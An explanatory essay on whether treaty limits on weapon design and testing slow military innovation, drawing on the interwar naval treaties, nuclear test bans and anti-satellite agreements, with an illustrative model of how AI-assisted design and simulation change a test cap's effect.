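# Treaty limits on weapon design and testing, and whether they slow military innovation

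## What it means to limit weapon design or testing

In arms control, states restrain their own and one another's weapons, usually through agreements. Most well-known agreements cap numbers, such as how many nuclear warheads or tanks each side may keep. Fewer limit the weapons themselves, for example by restricting how large a warship may be, how many new kinds of missile a state may introduce, or whether a state may explode a nuclear device to test the design. An early example is the five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons that a peace conference at The Hague adopted in 1899.

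Supporters hope that such limits slow the improvement of weapons. The arms control scholar Lawrence Scheinman wrote in 2003 that this hope lay behind decades of campaigning for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Campaigners were convinced that states could not develop new and more powerful nuclear arms without testing. There are reasons to doubt that limits slow improvement, and some of the same treaties have been praised for quite different effects.

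### Limits on numbers and limits on qualities

A quantitative limit caps how many weapons, or how much total tonnage, a state may have. For example, New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 700 deployed delivery vehicles (the missiles and bombers that carry warheads), 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers in all, according to *How to control?*, a chapter of an online course from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. A state within those limits could still replace an old missile with a better one.

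A qualitative limit restricts a weapon's characteristics or how a state may test it. For example, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional.

The line between quantitative and qualitative limits blurs when the permitted number is zero. The Consortium treats the elimination of a whole class of weapon as a quantitative limit of zero, whereas *What Is Arms Control?*, an introduction by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, classifies the ban on chemical weapons as a qualitative agreement. The INF Treaty combined both kinds of limit, since it set the number at zero for a class defined by range. For someone drafting a limit, the practical difference is in how inspectors verify it. Inspectors under New START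 mostly had to count, whereas verifying a range limit requires establishing how far a missile can fly, which is harder and leaves more room for argument.

Negotiators accept that difficulty because limits on numbers alone leave so much unrestricted. *Post-Helsinki Arms Control* calls SALT I, the US-Soviet strategic arms agreement of 1972, a noteworthy failure because it capped launchers while both sides went on improving accuracy, so it did not produce a stable balance. Some newer technologies cannot be counted at all. The Consortium gives the example of autonomy in weapons, which is a software function with no unit for an inspector to count.

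Qualitative limits differ in what they act on:

- **Properties.** The agreement fixes a measurable feature of the weapon, such as the displacement of a warship, the calibre of its guns or the range of a missile. Designers know exactly where the boundary lies and can build right up to it.
- **New types.** A state may keep and often replace the kinds of weapon it has, but may introduce few new kinds or none. A new type is a missile different enough from existing ones to count as new under the treaty's definition, so the definition carries nearly the whole weight of the limit.
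- **Tests.** A test ban is an agreed prohibition on a defined kind of test. It leaves the drawing board alone and forbids an event, such as a nuclear explosion, that other states have some chance of detecting.

The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* explains that a limit on nuclear tests is a qualitative limit because a test verifies a weapon's performance, reliability, safety and design yield, regardless of how many weapons there are.

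### From design to deployment

These limits could slow a weapon at different stages of its development. Engineers first design the weapon by choosing its shape, materials and parts and calculating how it should behave. A workshop then builds a prototype. In testing, the engineers fire, fly or detonate the prototype and compare their measurements with their calculations. Next comes certification, in which a responsible authority judges from the evidence whether the weapon will be safe and perform as specified. In deployment, factories produce the weapon and armed forces receive it. These stages often overlap in practice because a disappointing test sends the engineers back to the design, and most weapons are redesigned and retested several times.

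Innovation tempo is the time from one generation of a weapon to the next. If an air force fields a missile in 2000 and its successor in 2012, the tempo is twelve years. Tempo does not depend on how many missiles the air force buys. A state can build thousands of the same missile over decades, or build a handful of each model and replace the model every few years.

Most arms control agreements apply to weapons that states have already deployed. The Consortium calls measures that apply before production preventive arms control, and considers them rare because states are reluctant to give up a technology that may bring them an advantage. By its count, the Outer Space Treaty, which keeps weapons of mass destruction out of space, is the only such agreement left since the United States abandoned the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002. That count seems too strict, because nuclear test bans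 also apply before production, when designers want to know whether a new warhead works, and one has been in force since 1963.

### Treaties, moratoria and ways out

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, but only after several steps, which some of the best-known test limits never completed. Negotiators adopt a text, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it, formally consenting to be bound. In many countries the legislature has to approve ratification first. The United States was the first to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), in September 1996, but the Senate refused its consent in 1999, and the country still has not ratified it. A state that did not sign in time can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of select depositary terms*.

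A treaty becomes binding law when it enters into force. According to the Samoa Ombudsman's *Key definitions* (2022), this typically happens only after a fixed number of states have ratified or acceded to it, not when the text is adopted. The drafters of the CTBT chose a stricter rule. Scheinman recounts that they considered requiring a certain number of ratifications, but instead required ratification by all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. The CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that prepares for the treaty's entry into force, reports that 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified. The treaty is still not in force because it lacks ratifications from nine of the 44. One of the nine is Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

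A moratorium is a halt that one or more states declare without a binding treaty. According to the Consortium, governments may prefer such informal restraint because they can act quickly, avoid a ratification fight at home, and leave if conditions change. However, other states have no legal right to demand compliance. The United States, for instance, has not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008, but the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* (2026) points out that this restraint has never become statute.

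Countries can show restraint in testing even when the law is weak. The CTBTO counts nuclear tests on 10 occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before. Only North Korea has tested in this century, most recently in 2017. The halt is now less certain to last because both the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

States can also leave treaties that are in force, though withdrawal clauses usually require notice and a reason. The CTBT has no end date, but a party may withdraw on six months' notice if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have "jeopardized its supreme interests". A treaty can also expire without any party withdrawing, as New START did.

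### Yield, fission and thermonuclear weapons

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a million. A 1974 US-Soviet treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

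A fission weapon gets its energy by splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei in a chain reaction, in which each split releases neutrons that split more nuclei. A thermonuclear weapon uses a fission explosion to compress and heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, and its yield can be far larger. Scheinman reports the argument that a state may be able to build a simple fission bomb without testing it, but would need tests for a more complex thermonuclear one. Some experts add that a new nuclear state would also need tests to make warheads small enough for missiles. If they are right, a test ban does little to prevent a first crude bomb but greatly hinders the development of thermonuclear weapons and missile warheads. A state that finished its thermonuclear tests before the ban would keep what it learned from them.

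### The agreements

The historical evidence comes from eleven agreements and declarations.

| Year | Agreement | What it limited | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Hague declaration on balloons | Dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons or by similar new methods | Expired after its five-year term |
| 1922 | Washington Naval Treaty | Size and guns of the largest warships, and their total tonnage | Expired at the end of 1936 |
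| 1930 | London Naval Treaty | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines, by size, guns and total tonnage | Naval limits expired at the end of 1936 |
| 1936 | Second London Naval Treaty | Size and guns of warships, without caps on total tonnage | Lapsed after war began in 1939 |
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | In force |
| 1972 | ABM Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles: how many to deploy, which kinds to develop and test | Ended with US withdrawal in 2002 |
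| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | In force |
| 1979 | SALT II | Numbers of long-range missiles and bombers, and new types of missile | Never entered into force |
| 1983 | Soviet moratorium on anti-satellite weapons | Launching such weapons into space while other states held back | Defunct; Russia has since destroyed a satellite in a test |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions | Not in force; nine required ratifications missing |
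| 2022 | US pledge on anti-satellite missiles | Destructive tests of missiles launched from the earth at satellites | Never legally binding |

Several rows combine different kinds of limit. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped total tonnage as well as the size of each ship, and SALT II mainly limited numbers. The 1899 declaration fits least well because it forbade a way of using weapons, but it is an early case of a limit with a built-in end date. Only two of the eleven are binding law today, and both limit nuclear tests. Eleven cases are too few to support strong conclusions, and a world war would have ended the naval treaties however well they were drafted.

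### Slowing, redirecting or preserving a lead

How such limits affect the pace of innovation is disputed. The CTBTO maintains that ending nuclear tests curbs both upgrades to existing arsenals and the creation of new, more advanced generations of weapons, which would slow innovation. But the CTBTO's task includes promoting the treaty, and the drop in the number of tests does not settle the question, because states could have kept changing their warheads while testing less.

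A limit may also lead to redirection, the shift of design effort from a limited kind of weapon to one the treaty does not limit. A navy that may not build bigger battleships can assign its best engineers to cruisers. Battleships then improve more slowly, but the navy as a whole may improve as fast as before, so looking only at battleships could overstate how much the treaty slowed innovation.

A limit may also preserve a lead. Experts consulted by Defense News agreed that if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up (Losey 2025, *Experts*). The Stimson Center likewise expects new tests to favour states with little test data, particularly China and North Korea, while the United States can rely on stockpile stewardship, its programme for maintaining warheads by experiment and simulation without nuclear explosions. According to an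 essay in War on the Rocks, an online strategy journal, the ABM Treaty similarly held back Soviet deployment when Congress would not pay for a matching American system, and let the United States keep testing new concepts until its technology was better. On this view, a treaty can slow one side and help the other, which gives the side that gains a good reason to sign.

Some limits may have no effect on innovation because the states concerned had little wish to do what they gave up. The Consortium warns that it is often unclear whether a state halts a programme out of restraint or because of technical and financial trouble. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that states should consider banning tests that create debris in orbit, partly because such tests have limited military use. That is a good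 reason to expect agreement, but it also means a ban would probably not slow military technology much. Judging whether a limit slowed innovation therefore requires estimating what states would have built without it, which nobody can observe directly.

Artificial intelligence makes the effect of a test ban harder to judge. Weapon designers already replace some physical tests with computer simulations. A surrogate model, which is a machine-learning model trained to reproduce a slow simulation's results quickly, could let them try many more designs in the same time. If the simulations are accurate enough to replace the banned tests, a ban would constrain designers much less. Otherwise, designers will have more candidate weapons than they can check, and the ban on physical testing could matter more than before.

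## Finding the step in development that a limit must slow

A limit changes innovation tempo only if it lengthens a step that takes up much of the time between one generation and the next. A simple formula helps to identify that step:

generation time = design time + building time + testing time

Building time here covers the prototypes, and testing time includes certification. The formula is crude, but it explains why the same limit can matter a great deal in one programme and hardly at all in another.

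### An example with invented numbers

Suppose engineers need 48 months to design a new missile, 24 months to build prototypes and 48 months to test them. These numbers are invented for illustration. The total is 120 months, so a new missile appears every ten years. The table adds three changes, one after another.

| Situation | Design | Building | Testing | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 48 | 24 | 48 | 120 |
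| AI makes design ten times faster | 4.8 | 24 | 48 | 76.8 |
| A cap on tests then doubles testing time | 4.8 | 24 | 96 | 124.8 |
| Simulation then replaces three quarters of the tests | 4.8 | 24 | 24 | 52.8 |

Making design ten times faster speeds up development of a missile generation only 1.6 times, because building and testing take as long as before. Even if design took no time, building and testing would still take 72 months. If a treaty then caps the number of tests per year and testing takes twice as long, the total rises to 124.8 months, slightly longer than before AI arrived. If simulation replaces three quarters of the tests and testing time falls in proportion, the total drops to 52.8 months. Even with the cap, the state then develops missiles 2.3 times faster than it did before AI.

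The cap adds 48 months whether or not the designers have AI. Without AI, it lengthens a generation from 120 to 168 months, or by 40 percent. With AI, a generation takes much less time, so the same 48 months lengthen it by 62.5 percent. Once simulation has replaced three quarters of the tests, the cap adds only 12 months, an increase of about 29 percent. A test limit therefore slows development by a larger percentage when design is faster, though good simulation reduces this effect. The share of tests that simulation can replace varies by type of weapon.

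Limits on a weapon's properties work differently. Suppose a cap on the missile's weight made it harder to design and doubled the design time. That would add 48 months to the generation before AI, but only 4.8 months afterwards. A weight cap could still prevent heavier missiles, but it would no longer do much to delay the next generation.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up the steps as if each began when the previous one ended. In practice, one team may test a missile while another designs its successor. If the teams worked fully in parallel, the slowest step would determine how often a new missile appeared. In the example, that step is testing, so a new missile would appear every 48 months, and faster design would not shorten that interval. The cap on tests would double it to 96 months.

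The formula also assumes that each step happens once. When a test fails, fast design makes the correction quicker, but the engineers still need another prototype and another test. Under a cap, they may have to choose between a longer programme and a weapon with more undiscovered faults. A government in a hurry can also field an untested design. In the example, doing so with AI-assisted design would cut the generation to 28.8 months, so a strict test ban could bring a weapon into service sooner but make it less reliable.

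It is not always clear when design begins, either. The physicist Kosta Tsipis, whom *A Brief Summary and Questions of Arms Control* quotes, described weapons as assembled from "building blocks" that mature separately. The modern cruise missile became possible when miniature electronics could be combined with a small, efficient jet engine. Researchers had worked on both for years before anyone could have said that the design of a cruise missile had begun.

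Budgets and political choices can affect the pace of development more than engineering does. Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) describes the British navy's rule, for much of the nineteenth century, of never introducing a development that would make existing ships obsolete, but being ready to overtake any rival that did. France launched a steam battleship in 1850 that outclassed everything Britain had, and Britain launched a ship in response two years later. Under that rule, a limit on British designers would have changed little as long as France did nothing. Rising costs can also lengthen the time between weapon generations without any treaty. *Post-Helsinki Conventional Arms Control* (Krause 1991) cites an estimate that the real cost of each new weapon rose by about five percent a year.

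Production comes after the steps in the formula, but it determines when a new weapon matters militarily. Huntington thought the inventor usually loses its advantage because moving a weapon from first design to use in quantity takes several years, during which knowledge of it leaks out and the rival starts its own programme. War can shorten this process, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that the war in Ukraine has cut development cycles from years to months. A peacetime cap on tests would do little to slow development in such a war, since soldiers can try a new weapon in combat and report back within days.

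### Four possible results

If a limit affects innovation at all, it may stop a weapon's development, slow it, redirect it or preserve one side's lead. Each of these effects leaves different evidence.

| Result | What happens to the limited weapon | What happens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | No new generation appears and programmes close | Other weapons develop as before |
| Slows | New generations still appear, at longer intervals | Other weapons keep their old tempo |
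| Redirects | New generations appear later or not at all | Engineers and money move, and another weapon improves faster |
| Preserves a lead | The trailing state loses more time than the leader | The gap between the two lasts longer than it would have |

One limit can produce several of these results. According to War on the Rocks, arms agreements moved the US-Soviet competition to fields that suited American organisations better, which would be both redirection and a preserved lead.

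A limit can redirect development to weapons very similar to the limited one. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) capped tanks, armoured combat vehicles and combat aircraft. Krause reports that Soviet negotiators worried NATO might add armour and a bigger gun to an armoured vehicle just under the weight limit, in effect making it a new tank. He also thought the treaty might steer research towards technologies it did not cover, such as hypervelocity missiles.

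Who proposed a limit is a clue to whether it preserves a lead. Huntington observed that the stronger side in a race often proposes a "holiday" during which nobody adds weapons. Winston Churchill repeatedly offered Germany a pause in naval building between 1912 and 1914, when Britain was ahead, and the Germans saw no benefit in it. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* describes the same pattern from the lagging side. Russian governments, which were usually behind in technology, often called for bans on new weapons, while American diplomats often called for a freeze on existing forces. A proposal is only evidence of what a government expected, and that expectation may have been wrong.

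A limit that narrows the technological gap between rivals could speed up innovation. *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (Koubi, 1998) found that countries put the most resources into developing weapons when they are technologically level, and that leader and follower both try harder when the follower catches up. If that is right, a treaty that holds back only the leader may bring the rivals level and lead both to spend more on whatever research the treaty still allows.

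### Measuring an effect on tempo

The simplest method is to list the dates on which successive generations of a weapon entered service and compare the tempo before and after the limit. This can show that the tempo changed and roughly when, but not why. The sample is also small, since a twenty-year treaty covers only two generations if each takes ten years. And the tempo before the limit may be a poor guide to what would have happened without it. According to Huntington, a sailing warship of 1850 was not fundamentally different from one of 1650, yet steam and iron transformed navies within the next fifteen years, so a projection from the earlier tempo would have been badly wrong.

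Comparing the limited weapon with one the treaty does not limit deals with some of these problems, because a fall in all budgets or a technology that helps everyone should affect both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that generations of a limited missile lengthen from ten years to fifteen while generations of an aircraft outside the treaty shorten from ten years to eight. Technology may have been shortening every generation by two years, in which case missile generations would also have fallen to eight years and the limit added seven. Or the limit may have pushed missile engineers into aircraft work, in which case the treaty added five years to missile generations and cut two from aircraft generations. The dates fit both explanations equally well. The comparison is therefore least reliable when a limit redirects effort, and the best comparison weapon is one that could not easily have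 taken over the limited weapon's engineers or its military task.

Programme records can help to choose between such readings, because budgets, laboratory reports, test schedules and minutes may show whether officials cancelled a design because of a treaty, or where the engineers went next. *A Brief Summary and Questions of Arms Control*, the conclusion to four histories of American weapons programmes, uses such records to study anti-satellite weapons and finds that the negotiations of 1962 and 1968 had an ambiguous or perhaps inconsequential effect. The United States cancelled its major programmes, but Soviet work on an orbital satellite interceptor continued. Low-level American research also went on, much of it under the missile defence budget, and by 1976 it had made a new anti-satellite programme possible, although the dates of deployed weapons alone would have suggested a long halt.

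The same study had far less evidence on Soviet research than on American research, so a method that depends on archives will tend to describe the more open side. Even with good archives, historians disagree about why the United States put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. One short account attributes the decision to technological momentum, while three longer studies found that policymakers wanted the weapon. Officials made all the decisions in secret, including the decision to buy it.

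Finally, experts can be asked to estimate what a state would have built without the limit. Only this method addresses that question directly, and it can draw on knowledge that was never written down. But nobody can check the answers, and people who worked on a programme may have reasons to exaggerate how much a treaty held them back or how much it achieved. They may know even less about the other side. Huntington reports that in 1914 the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than theirs, while the French believed the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. If general staffs misjudged something as simple as the size of an army, estimates of what a rival would have invented need wide margins of error. It helps to ask each expert which step of development the limit lengthened and by how many months, because other people can then compare that answer with the records.

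### Is slower innovation worth having?

Huntington doubted that governments should try to slow innovation. He compared an arms race in numbers to a marathon that ends only when one side is exhausted or goes to war. He compared a race in quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line, so neither side stayed ahead for long. By 1858, for example, France had matched Britain's 29 steam battleships, even though Britain still had 35 sailing battleships to France's ten. Huntington also thought that a race in quality put less strain on a country's people, because it replaced old weapons with new ones instead of adding more of everything.

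He therefore thought that limits on numbers were useful because they pushed competition into quality, and that limits on quality were dangerous because they pushed it into numbers. He warned that a ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles "might well be disastrous" if both sides responded by mass-producing aircraft and building bases. Comparing generations of weapons would miss this kind of redirection, because the effort goes into making more of an existing weapon.

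Huntington's evidence was thin. He listed thirteen arms races since 1840, and most of them combined larger forces with new technology. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its director, Jeremy Stone, objected that a long race leaves more time for a smaller conflict to escalate. He also argued that the weaker side might pull ahead and be unwilling to wait while the other caught up. The second objection seems stronger, since Huntington's case for safety depends on neither side gaining a decisive lead. Koubi (1999) points out in *Military Technology Races* that a major innovation can dramatically change the international distribution of power.

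Other theorists of the period judged arms control by a different standard. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) noted that thinking on the subject had recently changed, largely because of new attention to safeguards against surprise attack. A year later, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out three aims in *Strategy and Arms Control*: making war less likely, making it less destructive if it came, and reducing the cost of preparing for it. Slower innovation was not one of these aims, though it could serve any of them. A limit could also serve them without slowing innovation, for example by keeping both sides from deploying a weapon that rewards striking first. Whether a treaty meets these aims is therefore a separate question from whether it slows innovation.

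In more recent work on what states can agree to limit, the US think tank CNAS (2022) lists research, development, production, fielding and use as points where an agreement can act. Research is the hardest of these to limit. Krause considered limits on research topics or research spending virtually impossible to implement, and proposed limits on testing prototypes instead. Verification is part of the reason. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes up a question that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked in 2020: why arms control is so rare when arms are so costly. Ideal inspections would reveal only whether a state was complying, but real ones can expose military secrets. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article in the journal *International Organization*, adds that limits on a technology need more intrusive monitoring when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.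 Design work on a computer is hard to inspect without exposing secrets and hard to identify as military, whereas a missile flight is much easier for outsiders to recognise.

Koubi concluded in 1998 that treaties restricting research and development are possible only early in a race, before any major breakthrough. Krause quotes an analyst who expected controls to come later, after the first tests but before large-scale production. The two views are compatible if they concern different limits, since a ban on production can wait until a prototype works, while a limit on tests achieves much less once the decisive tests are over. Fast-moving technology makes the earlier date harder to meet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports a warning from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that AI may advance while negotiations are still under way. In the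 missile example, a treaty that took five years to negotiate would have been ready halfway through one generation. With AI-assisted design, good simulation and no cap yet in force, a generation would take 40.8 months, so the treaty would not be ready until the next one was under way.

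## Limiting size and gun calibre: the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s show how designers respond to limits on a weapon's size. Five navies worked to the same limits for over a decade, and historians can now compare the weights that governments declared with the ships' actual weights.

The treaties grew out of a building race that few governments could afford. After the First World War the United States was talking about a fleet that would overtake the Royal Navy, and Japan was working towards eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers (fast ships with battleship guns). Britain would normally have outbuilt both, but the war had left it nearly bankrupt, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a naval history blog article. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in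 Washington by proposing that the powers immediately stop building their largest ships. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in February 1922.

### What the Washington treaty limited

The treaty, which the State Department printed as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States, defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a calibre (bore width) above 8 inches. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. No carrier could exceed 27,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches. No other warship could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches.

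The treaty also capped total tonnage, but only for capital ships and carriers.

| Country | Capital ships, total tons | Carriers, total tons | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | No total |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | No total |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | No total |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | No total |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | No total |

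The last column is empty because the negotiators failed to agree. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. It also wanted to abolish submarines, which France refused.

The most drastic provision was a halt. No signatory could begin a new capital ship until ten years after 12 November 1921, and even then only to replace a ship that was twenty years old. The halt had several exceptions:

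- Britain could build two new ships within the 35,000-ton limit, and had to scrap four old ones when they were finished.
- The United States could finish two battleships that were nearly complete, and had to scrap two old ones.
- France and Italy, whose fleets were older, could begin new ships in 1927, 1929 and 1931.
- Any country could immediately replace a ship that it lost by accident.

Navies could still improve their existing ships within narrow limits. They could add up to 3,000 tons to each ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines, but most could not thicken its side armour or change its main guns. This clause soon caused an argument because, as gunnery improved, navies wanted to tilt their guns higher to fire further. The United States first read the clause as forbidding this, but later adopted Britain's view that it did not.

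The treaty did not provide for inspections. Each government had to tell the others when it began and finished a capital ship or carrier, and report the ship's length, width, draught (how deep it sat in the water) and tonnage.

### Standard displacement

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. That weight changes as the crew loads or uses fuel, food and ammunition, so a limit of 10,000 tons means little unless negotiators specify how much the ship is carrying. The Americans objected to the obvious rule of counting a fixed share of the supplies, such as half or two thirds. Their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed far more fuel than Italian ships built for the Mediterranean, so the rule would have left an American ship less weight for guns and armour than an Italian one of the same official size.

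The negotiators settled on standard displacement, the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition, stores and drinking water on board, but without fuel or reserve feed water (the spare water for its boilers). No ship ever sailed in that condition, but the definition gave every navy the same measure and did not count fuel for a long voyage against the limit. It also made the official figure much smaller than the fully loaded weight. Britain's Kent class cruisers, the first it built to the new limits, had a standard displacement of 9,750 to 9,870 tons and weighed 13,400 to 13,540 tons fully loaded, according to the warship reference site Navypedia.

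Oil accounts for most of the difference, since each ship could carry 3,200 to 3,400 tons of it. If the treaty had counted half the oil, the same ships would have measured around 11,400 tons, and their designers would have had to cut about 1,400 tons elsewhere.

### One cruiser's weight budget

The Kent class also shows how little 10,000 tons allowed. The designers put the main guns and speed first, according to *Allied Warships*, a reference work on naval vessels. They chose eight 8-inch guns, engines of 80,000 horsepower for a speed of 31.5 knots, and a long, high hull that could keep that speed in bad weather. They used the remaining weight for protection. *County class cruiser*, an encyclopedia article on the wider group that included the Kents, lists side plating one inch thick, enough to stop shell splinters but not shells, and a deck of an inch and a quarter over the machinery. The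 finished ships were 150 to 250 tons under the limit.

By a rough calculation, that spare weight could have thickened the ship's side armour by between one and two inches. This assumes a belt 110 metres long and 3 metres high on each side, or 660 square metres in total. An extra inch of steel over that area takes up about 17 cubic metres and weighs about 130 tons. A six-inch belt, five inches thicker than the Kents' belt, would have added about 650 tons, and the designers would have had to give up guns, speed or seaworthiness to fit it.

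Italy gave up speed for armour in its second class of treaty cruisers. The first, the Trento class, had engines of 150,000 horsepower and an armour belt 70 millimetres thick, and one of them passed 35 knots on trials. The Zara class that followed had engines of 95,000 horsepower, a speed of 32 knots and a belt of 150 millimetres. Even with the less powerful engines, the Zaras weighed well over the treaty limit of 10,000 tons.

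American designers erred in the opposite direction. The navy feared that its cruisers would be too heavy, so it offered builders bonuses for saving weight. The first two, the Pensacola class, came out at 9,100 tons, which left 900 tons unused that could have gone into armour. By then it was too late to add the armour cheaply.

### Using the wording

Several navies added weight to their ships without breaking treaty rules, or without admitting that they had. American designers planned to balance the weight of the guns by carrying water in the rear overhangs of the turrets instead of lead, which would have counted toward the treaty limit. *Treaty Cruiser*, an article on the American designs, describes this as drinking water, but the only water the treaty excluded was reserve feed water for the boilers, so the plan was lawful only with that.

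The boldest interpretation of the treaty concerned the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga. The treaty let each country build up to two carriers of 33,000 tons, above the ordinary limit of 27,000, and use the unfinished hulls of ships that it would otherwise have to scrap. The Americans found that they could not make good carriers within 33,000 tons, so they decided that the treaty's allowance of 3,000 tons for protecting "existing tonnage" against aircraft and submarines also covered these conversions. Naval Gazing reports that the navy listed both ships at 33,000 tons, with a note, for most of their careers, although they displaced 36,000. The argument was weak because the allowance came from a rule about rebuilding old ships, but it was public, so other governments could object to it.

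The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons built exclusively to carry aircraft, so a smaller ship built for the same purpose did not count towards Japan's 81,000-ton carrier limit. Japan used this gap when it planned the carrier Ryujo to fall under 10,000 tons. The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of warships of up to 10,000 tons, so it would have allowed a navy to build a dozen such ships.

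### Declaring less than the ship weighed

Other governments simply gave false figures. The table compares official and actual standard displacement, and includes the two American carriers for comparison.

| Ships | Official tons | Actual tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexington and Saratoga (United States) | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |
| Zara class cruisers (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,326–11,712 | 13–17% |
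| Littorio class battleships (Italy) | 35,000 | About 40,100 | 15% |
| Mogami class cruisers (Japan) | 8,500 | About 11,000 | 29% |

Italy used the extra weight to make each ship better. Japan had a further reason to understate its ships' weight, because the London treaty of 1930 had also capped total cruiser tonnage by the time it built the Mogamis. By declaring four ships at 8,500 tons each instead of about 11,000, Japan hid roughly 10,000 tons, a tenth of its allowance for cruisers of that type.

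The Mogamis also entered service with the wrong guns for their eventual purpose, fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, because the 1930 treaty allowed Japan only twelve cruisers with larger ones. From 1939, when the treaties no longer bound Japan, the navy replaced these with ten 8-inch guns per ship. A reader's comment under the Naval Gazing article claims that the turret openings had been the right size for 8-inch guns from the start, which would mean that Japan had designed the ships for the swap. The comment cites no evidence, but the speed with which all four ships changed over makes the claim plausible.

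Cheating on this scale was possible because a ship's weight is hard to judge by eye. An observer can estimate its length and width from a photograph, but not how deep the hull goes when the tanks are empty. The 2,500 tons that Japan concealed in each Mogami made a hull about 200 metres long and 20 metres wide sit less than a metre deeper. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide about 30 percent excess weight by misreporting the draught, and that a larger excess became increasingly obvious. All the ships in the table fall within that margin.

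Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) defends the treaties against the charge that they restrained only honest states. It argues that it was better to face a "10,000-ton" cruiser of 12,000 tons than one of 20,000 tons with 10-inch guns. This seems right about size, but an excess of 1,500 tons could double a cruiser's armour, so an honest navy's individual ships were still at a disadvantage.

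### Saving weight, and going too far

The limits on tonnage pushed engineers to save weight. American builders used electric welding far more than before, which avoided the weight of overlapping plates and rivets, and they used aluminium where they could. Japanese designers did the same on the Mogamis, which had a compact, welded aluminium superstructure and ten boilers instead of the twelve on earlier classes. These methods were advances in shipbuilding rather than new weapons, and they were useful with or without a treaty.

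Japan pushed its warship designs past what its engineers understood. The 1930 treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons and under from all limits, and Japan planned twenty torpedo boats of 535 tons to stay under that threshold. Each carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, a heavy load for such a small hull. One of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm on 12 March 1934, sixteen days after its completion. The navy rebuilt the class with smaller guns, half as many torpedo tubes and more weight low down, which brought the boats to 600 tons and slowed them by two knots. It cancelled the sixteen it had not yet built.

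The accident forced the navy to check the stability of all its recent ships and those under construction. On the Mogamis, designers lowered the superstructure and removed a planned aircraft hangar, according to Navypedia, and they cut the boilers on the last two ships from ten to eight. These changes dealt with top-heaviness, but trials showed that the hull was also too weak and bent even in slight seas. In 1935, during exercises in which Japan's Fourth Fleet played the enemy, a typhoon badly damaged the hulls of the Mogami and its sister ship Mikuma. The volunteer-written Military Wiki reports cracked welds and says that the navy then added bulges to the hulls. The bulges raised the displacement to 11,200 tons and reduced the speed by two knots.

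The treaties were only partly to blame for the overloading of Japan's Mogami-class cruisers. Japan had already allowed itself about 2,500 tons more on each ship than it declared, and its designers still overloaded them. They were trying to make each ship stronger than its foreign equivalent because Japan was allowed fewer of them, and a limit on total tonnage encourages that. The limits also removed the margin that normally covers a designer's mistakes. Japan had intended the next two cruisers as further Mogamis, but they needed a new hull design before work could begin.

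### Building what the limits left open

The Washington treaty had its largest effect on cruisers, the ships it restricted least. The negotiators had based the cruiser limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns on an existing British class, the Hawkins. The limit was so high that navies treated it as a target. *Washington Naval Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, reports that no navy was willing to build cruisers below the maximum size, and that navies then competed to build ships of that size.

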